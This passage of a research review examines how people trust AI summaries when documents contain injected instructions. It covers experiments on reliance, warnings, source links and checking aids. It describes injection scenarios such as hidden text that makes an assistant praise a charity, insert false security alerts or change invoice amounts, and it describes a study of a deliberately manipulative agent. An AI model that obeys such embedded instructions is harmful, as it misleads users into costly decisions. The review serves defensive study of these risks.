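*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) notes that most research on attacks against AI examines how models behave, not the people who rely on them. The evidence about readers therefore comes mainly from experiments on advice, shopping and search, most of which did not involve injected instructions.

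### How readily people adopt a wrong answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance on an assistant changes with experience. Reliance means acting on or adopting what the assistant says, regardless of how much people say they trust it.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model from OpenAI with instructions to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The first four conversations established how often the adviser was right, and the fifth tested how much that record influenced participants. Some participants learned the correct answer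 after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

The third experiment made persuasion difficult. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of participants who adopted it.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
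|---|---|---|
| Participants received feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Participants received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, participants had little confidence on the fifth question, and the assistant persuaded them about 90% of the time, whatever its record.

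Jones and colleagues reasonably present the difference between 67% and 21% as evidence that people can learn how far to rely on an assistant. For injected instructions, though, the 67% is the most worrying figure in the table. These participants had seen the assistant proved right four times, and two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer because of it. A built-in assistant that accurately summarises hundreds of emails builds up the same kind of record, but the reader cannot use that record to judge its summary of the one email that contains an injected instruction.

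In the fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls only when people learn of mistakes. Readers of summaries seldom get such feedback, so they have trouble calibrating their trust.

### Who readers hold responsible

None of the experiments asked readers where they thought a sentence in a summary came from, so the evidence about attribution is indirect. Jones and colleagues asked participants in their first experiment why the adviser had said incorrect things. On a seven-point scale, those with the consistently wrong assistant gave 5.7 to the explanation that it had made errors and 5.9 to the explanation that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer.

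The second explanation was true, but participants rated the two almost equally. They could see that the assistant was unreliable but couldn't tell whether anyone was using it against them. A donor who catches a mistake in a summary may likewise assume the assistant is just unreliable and have no reason to suspect that someone edited the report.

This supports only part of the premise about attribution. It suggests that readers don't readily think of an outsider, but not that they regard the answer as the platform's own view. Some may see the assistant as a separate product with its own faults. The name and design of the summary box probably affect how readers see the assistant, but the experiments did not vary them.

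### Whether the assistant's voice adds belief

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues appears at first to be direct evidence that people believe an assistant more than a human source. Some participants discussed the questions with a language model, and others with another participant who was told to argue for an assigned answer. People ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures cover all conversations, including those where the two sides already agreed.

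The researchers called both the human and the AI advisers "an advisor", so participants had to guess which they had. Of the participants with a model, 94% guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human thought they were talking to an AI. This belief made no significant difference to whether the human adviser persuaded them. The model's messages were also about four times as long as the humans', and the human advisers often knew little about the question. The experiment therefore shows that a language model argues better than a randomly chosen stranger, but not that people believe a statement more because it comes from an AI.

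One condition in the third experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the assistant's name. Instead of having a conversation, some participants saw one line that named the assistant as the source and gave an answer without reasons. This persuaded 17% of them to give up the answer they were most sure of, compared with 42% for conversations and about 3% expected by chance. The assistant's word alone therefore had some influence, though less than its arguments. Most summaries fall between an unexplained answer and a conversation, since they give a few reasons but don't respond to objections.

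Fan and colleagues also found that people respond mainly to what an assistant says. They showed more than 200 participants AI recommendations with explanations, and most based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI system behind it. Wrong recommendations with persuasive explanations received almost as much trust as correct ones with ordinary explanations.

Labels that say who wrote a text have a more complicated effect. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants judged research summaries written by people, written by a language model, or edited by one. Their reported trust was neutral when they did not know about the model's involvement and positive when they did. Estimated trust was highest for edited summaries (0.83), followed by human-written ones (0.78) and model-written ones (0.54). Learning where a text came from seems to have reassured people, but they did not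 trust an AI author more than a human one.

### Summaries against customer reviews

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between a summary and its sources. Its shopping experiment, with 278 people in the United States, used real Amazon pages for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend and rated it three times: after seeing the seller's description, after seeing either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and after seeing the other.

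The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by manually reversing its judgements, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". They chose either favourable or unfavourable reviews and left the text of those reviews unaltered. Some participants therefore read a summary that contradicted the reviews beside it.

The summaries changed people's opinions, especially when they came first. The researchers estimated that a summary moved a participant's attitude towards the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when read before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when read afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. On Amazon and in Gmail, the summary usually comes first.

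Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. Among summaries that participants read first, the estimated shift was about 1.5 points for a negative summary and 0.3 for a positive one. This may be because the seller's description had already made people think well of the product, which left less room for improvement. The difference is mildly reassuring because authors with a stake in the summary mostly want praise for their own work, although a competitor might want a negative summary.

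Wang and colleagues predicted that people would side with the summary when it conflicted with the reviews, but the reviews had more influence. In cases of conflict, the reviews left 22.5% of attitude ratings unchanged, compared with 46.2% for the summaries. One participant explained, "I listen to people over AI." When the two sources agreed, neither had significantly more influence.

This result counts against the premise that readers believe a claim more when it comes from the assistant than when it comes from the document. People who saw both the reviews and the assistant's summary of them tended to move towards the reviews, even when they had read the summary first.

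Customer reviews are unusually credible because they come from several people who have used the product and seem to have nothing to gain. They also contain details, such as a camera shutter that jammed during a photoshoot, that make a short summary look vague by comparison. A stranger's email about a compromised password has none of these advantages, and a charity's praise of its own finances has few.

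How much credibility a claim gains by appearing in the assistant's answer probably depends on how much readers already trust the document. A claim from a customer review may lose credibility, while one from an unsolicited email may gain a lot, because most people would ignore a security warning from the sender. The published phishing demonstrations rely on the email case, but none of these experiments tested it.

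### A search summary with nothing new in it

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to supporting trust transfer. In its experiment, 2,004 American adults saw an invented page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw an AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

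All the information in the summary also appeared in the results below it. Even so, compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a favourable one rated the subject about 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale, and those who saw an unfavourable one rated it about 0.40 points lower. These effects are fairly small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Summaries about harms also reduced people's willingness to consume the product and changed their support for regulation. Summaries about benefits had no significant effect on either. A summary at the top of the page influenced attitudes more than one in the middle, but its position did not significantly affect the other two measures.

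The claims in the summary gained influence even though readers could already find them on the page. Trust transfer predicts this, but the summary also repeated only one side of a balanced set of results, and a human-written box that did the same might have had the same effect. Xu and colleagues did not include such a box, so they can't separate the effect of the assistant as a source from the effects of repetition and emphasis.

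One finding does suggest that the assistant's voice matters. People who said they trusted AI in general were more affected by favourable summaries, which is hard to explain by repetition alone. But the researchers measured this trust after participants had seen the page, so the summary could have influenced their answers.

The cause may not make much difference to a reader. Xu and colleagues show that omissions can change opinions without any false statements. The charity's summary contained an omission of this kind, since it left out the trustees' warning.

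### When the summary changes the message

Ordinary mistakes by a model can affect readers' decisions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that language models changed the sentiment of the texts they summarised in 26.5% of cases. The models tested are now old and mostly small, so current assistants may do this less often.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

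The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the message, for example from negative to positive, so the 32 points don't estimate how an average summary affects sales. People would naturally react differently to a glowing summary than to a critical review. The experiment is evidence that readers act on a distorted summary when they have nothing else to go on, but it doesn't test whether they would have believed the same praise less if a customer had written it.

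### Whether readers check

Several of these results depend on whether people look at the source. In the shopping experiment, reviews could correct a misleading summary because the researchers showed them to every participant. Wang and colleagues point out that shoppers on a real website may not look at the reviews. They cite a 2025 analysis by Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center, which found that people were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in their search results.

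Readers who click fewer links after seeing a summary may still check some answers. Someone who wants to know a shop's opening hours has no reason to visit three websites after reading the answer, and a reader might be more careful with an invoice than with a search result. But fewer clicks are what we would expect if people ask for summaries to avoid reading the sources.

People also have to notice a conflict before they can investigate it. In the shopping experiment, disagreement between the summary and the reviews made some people want to know more, but most were content to decide with what they had. Participants indicated that they had enough information in 80.6% of responses when the summary and reviews disagreed, compared with 89.3% when they agreed.

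The premise that readers seldom compare the assistant's answer with the document is therefore plausible, and better supported than the premise that they believe the assistant more than the document. Even readers who would trust the document more gain nothing from that preference unless they open it.

### Reported trust and actual influence

People are not very good at judging how much an assistant has influenced them. After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28% of cases.

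In about 28% of cases, participants gave the reviews more credit than the summary when the summary had moved their ratings more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases, and ranked the two sources correctly in the remaining two-thirds.

The researchers call this unrecognised reliance. They had not planned the analysis in advance, and helpfulness is an imperfect measure of influence. A person could change their mind after reading the summary, then find the reviews more helpful because they confirmed the new opinion. That person could reasonably value the reviews even though they did not change the rating any further.

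Jones and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. In their first experiment, participants who had just learned that the assistant had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. They still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. They had been unsure about this question, which may explain why they followed an adviser they considered poor.

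Surveys in which people say they distrust AI are weak evidence that a false summary won't affect them. Someone may sincerely call AI summaries unreliable and still act on one, because they have read nothing else on the subject.

Knowing about a bias may not remove its effect either. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of a study in which biased AI writing assistants changed people's attitudes. Warning people about the bias, before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce the change. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions in static text did, a difference similar to the one between conversations and one-line answers in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

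### A compromised security chatbot

The experiment closest to an injected instruction had only 15 participants, none of them security professionals. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told them that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help them set it up securely. They had to choose a password, configure a firewall, install antivirus software, set the screen lock and decide whether to encrypt the drive.

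For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced its model with one they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. An injected instruction similarly turns a trusted tool against the user's interests without the user's knowledge.

Participants distrusted the bad advice in 17 of the 28 cases with a clear rating, compared with 8 of 42 for the sound advice, but many followed the bad advice anyway. One person opened two risky firewall ports and then wrote that they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer. Another had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them because they had no experience of their own to rely on.

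Participants in Lit and colleagues' study followed the bad advice in more than half of the 30 tasks, but the paper's totals are inconsistent. Lit and colleagues report that eight participants followed all the advice and four followed some of it, which would come to 20 tasks. Elsewhere they give the total as 16.

Familiarity with the subject helped people recognize bad advice. Five of the six people who received bad advice about the screen lock distrusted it, because they could see the danger of leaving a work computer unlocked. Only two of six distrusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't know that the programs can interfere with each other. People who noticed bad advice tended to blame the chatbot itself. One supposed that it was trying to allow as much time as possible before the screen locked and had forgotten about security.

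This is useful evidence about how people reason when an assistant fails them, but the percentages deserve little weight. Each task's instructions were to act on the chatbot's advice, which must have encouraged some participants to follow advice they doubted. They also had no internet access, so they couldn't check the advice.

### How far the results apply to injected instructions

Readers respond to the words on the screen, regardless of what produced them. Experiments with wrong answers from any source are therefore relevant if the answer and the situation resemble those in a real attack. The table shows how the five main studies differ in this respect.

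| Study | Participants | What the assistant's output contained | What participants could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 1,057 in four experiments | Arguments for an assigned answer, sometimes false | Their own knowledge, and in some groups feedback |
| Wang and colleagues (shopping) | 278 | Judgements that researchers had reversed by hand | Four reviews, always on display |
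| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | One side of a balanced set of results | Twelve short results that they could not open |
| Alessa and colleagues | 70 | Drastic changes of message by the model itself | Nothing |
| Lit and colleagues | 15 | Bad advice from a retrained model | Their own knowledge |

The results apply best to slanted verdicts, which are much like Xu and colleagues' one-sided summaries. People who read these verdicts usually ask for a summary because they don't yet know what to think, which also makes them similar to the people who were easiest to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

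These experiments apply less well to injections that replace a fact, such as the amount on an invoice. A wrong amount contains no argument and doesn't seem biased, so readers may believe it more readily than anything the experiments tested, at least until they open the email itself.

False security alerts differ most from what the researchers tested. Participants never received an unrelated warning along with an answer, so the experiments don't show whether readers would find one alarming or suspicious.

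All five studies also took place in artificial conditions. Most participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, and some might have checked more carefully if their own money or password had been at stake. But they gave the task their full attention for a few minutes, which is more than most people give an email summary on a phone.

### The missing experiment

To test trust transfer directly, researchers would have to keep a claim the same and change only where it appears. They could give people a document, such as a charity's report, and assign them at random to one of four versions:

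- The document contains the false claim in plain sight, and there is no summary.
- The platform's assistant makes the claim in a summary, and the visible document does not contain it.
- The same summary appears in the same place, but under the name of the document's author.
- The assistant gives an accurate summary without the claim.

Comparing the claim in the document with the same claim in the assistant's summary would show whether readers believe it more when it appears in the summary. Comparing the two identical summaries would show how much of any increase comes from the assistant's name and how much from the summary being short and at the top. The accurate summary would provide a baseline for what people believe without seeing the claim.

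The document should be one click away so that the researchers can record who opens it. They should measure what people do, such as how much they would donate, as well as what they say they trust. Afterwards, they could ask participants where they read the claim and who was responsible for it, to test the premise about attribution. Participants should first use the assistant on several documents without injected instructions, because people normally encounter an injection after many good summaries.

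The experiment would need documents that differ in credibility, because a study with only one kind could easily reach a general conclusion that is wrong for the others. The shopping results suggest that readers might believe a claim less when the assistant repeats it than when they read it in a customer review, but might believe a warning much more from the assistant than from a stranger's email.

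No published study appears to have compared how much readers believe a claim when they read it in a document and when an assistant repeats it as its own. Fan and colleagues changed the explanation for a wrong answer but always presented it as the AI's. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talk to a deliberately manipulative AI agent, and some also see an interface that reveals its tactics. This tests a way of warning people, but the agent isn't repeating a claim from a document. Xu and colleagues mention their later study, still under review, in which participants could click on the search results, which could provide evidence about how often people check.

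The researchers could write the false summaries themselves, so the experiment would not require anyone to attack a real assistant. Jones and colleagues and Lit and colleagues both deceived their participants briefly, with ethics board approval, and explained the deception afterwards, and the same arrangement would work here.

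## Calibrated trust when some documents are hostile

Calibrated trust means relying on an assistant as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Readers who believe every summary will sometimes act on an injected instruction, but they would lose a useful tool if they stopped believing summaries altogether.

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected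 automated controllers that could have helped them.

Overreliance on an AI assistant means acting on a wrong answer, and underuse means rejecting a right answer or never asking for one. Reported trust is only what people say about the assistant, so it is separate from how they use it. Lee and See note that workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether a person relies on a machine.

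Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who doubted AI's competence but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge their questions. One admitted using it "way more than I probably should". Eight people are too few to generalise from, but their answers fit other evidence that reported trust is a poor guide to reliance. Reliance is calibrated only if people follow the assistant when it is right but not when it is wrong.

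### Reliability depends on the document

Users need to vary their trust in an assistant by document, even if a single level of trust would be accurate on average. Lee and See also ask how specific a person's trust is, meaning whether it changes when the task or situation changes what the automation can do. For a built-in assistant, the document is part of the situation. The same assistant may summarise a colleague's meeting notes well and a supplier's brochure badly on the same afternoon. Because its reliability depends on the document, a good record on ordinary documents can mislead users when one is hostile.

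Some simple arithmetic shows by how much. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let *e* be the assistant's ordinary error rate, *p* the share of documents that contain an injected instruction, and *s* the compliance rate. The chance that a document contains an instruction and the assistant obeys it is *ps*. If every obeyed instruction counts as a wrong answer, and ordinary errors are equally common in all other cases, then:

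reliability = (1 − *e*)(1 − *ps*)

| | Ordinary work email | Documents from interested authors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate, *e* | 4% | 4% |
| Share containing an instruction, *p* | 0.1% | 20% |
| Compliance rate, *s* | 5% | 50% |
| Reliability over all these documents | 95.995% | 86.4% |
| Reliability when a document does contain an instruction | 91.2% | 48% |

The assistant's ordinary error rate is 4% for both the work email and documents whose authors have a stake in the answer. For the work email, injected instructions add only 0.005 percentage points, or about one extra wrong summary in 20,000, which no reader would notice. For the other documents, they raise the share of wrong answers to 13.6%.

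Suppose a donor has used the assistant for 1,000 work emails and ten charity reports, and the reports carry the risk assumed in the second column. The assistant would have been correct about 95.9% of the time overall. That high rate would almost entirely reflect its performance on email, so it would be a poor guide to the eleventh report.

The errors also tend to be favourable. Of the 13.6 wrong answers per hundred, ten come from the assistant obeying instructions in a document, which an author with a stake in the verdict would write to get praise. The rest are ordinary mistakes, which can be too harsh or too kind. So with documents like these, a reader has more reason to doubt a favourable verdict than an unfavourable one.

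The second column is deliberately pessimistic. Its values for *p* and *s* are far above the averages that researchers have measured on the open web, though Forcepoint's unprotected summariser followed its one instruction every time. The example shows how much reliability could vary between kinds of document, but doesn't estimate the reliability of any real product.

Software that tries to measure an assistant's trustworthiness can make the same mistake as the donor. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that keeps a running estimate of its own trustworthiness and compares it with the user's trust. They tried it in hiring, financial and legal scenarios and recorded 144 steps of interaction. One flaw they found was that the estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task.

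### A false alert among real ones

The work email figures also give a case where checking is easy. Out of 100,000 emails, 100 would contain an injected instruction, and the assistant would obey five. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all five make the assistant add a false security alert to its summary, and that 200 other summaries report a security problem stated in the email itself, such as an IT department notice about a leaked password.

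Readers would then see 205 alerts, of which five (2.4%) are false. Someone who looked only at the alerts would find that nearly all of them came from the emails, and could reasonably get used to acting on them. The five false alerts may be worded just like the others.

A reader can tell the two groups apart completely by looking at the visible email, since the problem appears in the 200 emails but not in the other five. The example leaves out alerts that models invent by mistake, but those would be missing from the email too. The check takes little effort because a reader would have to open only about one email in 488 to do it.

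The check works only if the reader becomes suspicious when an alert in the summary is missing from the email. It also tests only whether the assistant reported the email faithfully. An ordinary phishing email may claim a false security problem in its visible text, and an accurate summary will repeat it, so the reader still has to decide whether to believe the sender.

Slanted verdicts are harder to tell from fair ones, because the document contains no correct verdict to compare them with. To check one, the donor would have to read the charity's accounts and form their own view, which is most of the work they wanted the assistant to do.

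### Who wrote the document, and what they gain

Advice to match one's trust to this formula sounds useless because no reader knows *p* or *s*. The platform may not know them either, and both can change when it switches models or attackers become interested in it.

Readers only need to know whether a document is more like the ordinary email or the documents from interested authors, not the numbers. They can often tell by asking who wrote it and what that person would gain from a favourable summary, as people already do with job references and advertisements.

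Lee and See's account of trust supports this approach. They group the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Under purpose they include a question from older research on persuasion, whether the other party has a motive to lie. A reader of summaries can't see the process, and past performance on other documents may mislead, but an author's motive is often obvious. The assistant itself may have no stake in a charity's reputation, but when it obeys an injected instruction, it serves the interests of someone who does.

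By this test, a colleague's meeting notes need little checking, but a product page, a job application or a charity's annual report needs more, at least if the reader is about to spend money or make a decision based on the summary.

Judging a document by its author will not catch every injected instruction. The apparent author may be innocent, as RWA.io's chief executive seems to have been when hidden text turned up in the company's report. A criminal can send email from a respectable organisation's address. In Martin and Yeung's test of Google Drive, the instruction was in a different file from the one the user asked about, so considering who wrote the requested file would not have helped.

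People are also inconsistent about what they check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which users failed to fact-check results that confirmed their existing beliefs. A donor who already admires a charity is therefore less likely to question a summary that praises it.

### The cost of distrusting everything

A reader who ignored all summaries of the 100,000 work emails would avoid about 4,000 ordinary errors and the five obeyed instructions, but would also lose 95,995 correct summaries. That may be sensible for emails where an error could do serious harm, such as one about a payment deadline, but hardly for a newsletter.

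Checking everything equally carefully has a similar drawback. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to match their checking to the known failures of each tool and task. For instance, it recommends checking every reference a chatbot produces from memory, because chatbots often get the details wrong. Students who check everything equally waste time and don't develop the judgement the course is meant to teach.

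Many attempts to reduce overreliance push people towards general distrust. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the model GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice. Others saw the words the model was least certain about highlighted, or received advice that implied an answer without stating it.

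These aids reduced overreliance mostly by making people use less of the advice, including the good advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at deciding when to follow the model, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, participants became more confident after deciding wrongly.

If an experiment measures only how often people reject wrong answers, an aid that made them reject every answer would get a perfect score. Evidence about warnings and checking aids is therefore much more useful when it also includes how often people accept correct answers.

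### Warnings

The most common aid is a warning that the AI can make mistakes. In a randomised trial, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw advice under ChatGPT's name that argued for the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

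The warning had no detectable effect. The students gave the advice about half as much weight as people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so they may already have been as sceptical as the warning could make them. The warning might do more for someone who trusts an assistant too much. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to assistants that speak for an organisation, such as a company's service chatbot. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

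Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, because a person may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored the warning, didn't check the answer, or checked it and missed the error. They also point out that an organisation that posts a disclaimer may be advertising the same system as reliable.

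Warning people that a model may have been prompted to persuade them has worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying that such models can make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively.

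Without the notice, participants moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the position the model argued for. Warnings reduced the shift by about 48%, though the combined estimate in points was a more modest reduction of about 2. Participants' trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for worked no better than the general notice.

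The two experiments don't establish that people respond more to a possible motive than to a possible mistake, because they differed in too many other ways. Orchinik and Rand's participants were members of the public discussing politics, while Kıyak and colleagues' were medical students reading a diagnosis. A stronger response to motive would, however, fit Lee and See's point about motives to lie.

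Such a notice may also be less effective in an inbox. Every model in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether the notice would make people discount honest answers too. Participants read the notice once, just before a conversation, whereas an email user might see it fifty times a day and stop noticing it. Neither experiment tested a warning that a document's author may have tried to influence its summary.

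Longer training doesn't fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. All of them could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice, which contained planted errors for one group and was error-free for the other. The group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

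### Attribution and links to the source

An assistant can attribute each claim to its source so that readers don't mistake a document's claim for the platform's finding. This is the simplest way to give readers something to check rather than just worrying them. But an injected instruction can affect the wording of a summary, including its attributions, so readers can't rely on them when an injection succeeds, which is when they matter most.

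Attribution also doesn't cancel a summary's influence. Amazon's review summaries open with "Customers say" and end with a note that AI generated them from customer reviews. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, such summaries still changed people's opinions of the products. The experiment didn't include summaries without the attribution, so the attribution may have reduced the effect somewhat.

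Links are more useful because they let the reader leave the summary. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer factual and reasoning questions with ChatGPT. Participants gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

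Questioning ChatGPT further was less useful. When participants returned to the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, they kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell.

The researchers then ran a larger experiment with prepared answers, half of them wrong. According to Blanchard and colleagues' review, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) draws a likely reason from earlier research: explanations rarely help people work with AI because they don't help verify the answer.

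Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three aids for checking AI answers. They showed 162 people answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against three passages from it, and a third against an AI-written explanation of the answer.

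| Aid | Time for a correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy are not statistically significant, but people made very different kinds of mistakes depending on what they were shown. Based on the averages, people with the AI explanation accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for the full article and 19% for the passages. However, people with the passages rejected correct answers more often, about 16% of the time, compared with 9% for the full article and 2% for the explanation.

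Participants who saw the AI explanation reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, apparently because of the explanation. They did not report trusting the explanation itself more than other groups trusted their passages or articles.

Irons and colleagues told the explaining model to justify whatever answer it received, though it sometimes objected anyway. A neutral second opinion might do less harm. But their setup resembles a donor doubting a verdict and asking the same assistant to explain it. The injected instruction is still in the context, so the explanation may defend the verdict that the instruction produced.

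A conventional keyword search, not a language model, picked the passages in the experiment. If the assistant picked them, an injected instruction could influence its choice, and every link might lead to a real sentence praising the charity. A separate search program doesn't follow instructions, but its choice still depends on the words in the answer. A search for support for "strong finances" might miss the trustees' warning on page 31.

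Links therefore work best against added alerts and replaced facts. If a link leads to a blank area of the page, or the amount there differs from the summary, the reader has found a problem. Links work less well against omissions, because a summary has no link to what it left out. Irons and colleagues found some evidence of this limit when they looked separately at answers that were lists or summaries. For these, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation, and probably somewhat more accurate than those with the passages.

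### Reading first and pausing to think

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AI summaries had less influence when people had already read the reviews, so a platform could show the source before the summary. Gmail could do this for short messages by displaying the email above its overview. Making people read a 40-page report first would defeat the purpose of summarizing it, but a platform could still put the opening page or the main table of figures before the summary.

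Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *VArify* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including delaying the answer, asking for the user's own judgement first, and prompting the user to consider risks and alternatives. These pauses encourage reflection but don't show users where an error is. A donor who stops to think about a summary still doesn't know that the report contains a warning about reserves.

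Pauses also take time and reduce users' goodwill. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people took significantly longer when the advice only implied an answer. A platform that sells its assistant as a way to save time has little reason to slow every user down, but it could reserve the pause for actions that involve payments or passwords, or are otherwise hard to reverse.

Even a compulsory check may achieve little if people approve the work without looking at it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for reviewing research papers that stops at several points until the user approves its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 participants rated how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking. The average was 3.02 out of 5, the lowest score for any positively worded statement in the survey, but 35% gave a 4 or 5. People who expected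 the assistant to save them more time tended to trust its unchecked summaries more.

These are ratings and not observations, so they don't show how many people skipped the checks, and there was no version without checkpoints for comparison. But the result gives a platform reason to doubt that clicking "approve" means anyone has read the material. Islam and colleagues suggest that designers should decide how much verification each checkpoint requires, for example by making the user open a source.

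Showing people how certain the AI is may not be enough to make them pause, even when the stated certainty is accurate. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer, practised with an AI that was about 94% accurate, and then worked without it. Only those who had seen a version that understated its certainty became better at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Accurate probabilities and plain yes-or-no answers had no such effect. The group that improved did so by becoming less confident in general, and was not clearly better at telling the cells apart.

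A certainty score would be a weak way to detect injected instructions, because a model that follows an injected instruction to call a charity's finances strong may assign high certainty to those words.

### Interfaces that expose manipulation

The largest effect in these studies came from showing people the manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked an AI agent for advice, and the agent secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked for help managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants saw a warning after the agent's third reply, along with tags on manipulative messages. Opening a tagged message highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic and the agent's hidden aim.

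Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People who saw the labels also thought the agent was less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned.

People can evidently recognise manipulation and still go along with some of it. The labels made little or no difference to participants' confidence in their own belief, which rose by about 11 points in both groups. The labels reduced participants' intention to act on the advice, but lowered their opinion of the agent's ethics and intentions more. Even with labels on the screen, about 40% of participants' messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives.

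Every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so the experiment doesn't show how the interface would affect trust in an honest one. False labels could make people reject good advice, and missing labels could make them believe an answer was safe.

The labels were also unusually accurate because they came from the agent's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. The researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone but gave up. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and an automatic classifier agreed with them barely more than expected by chance.

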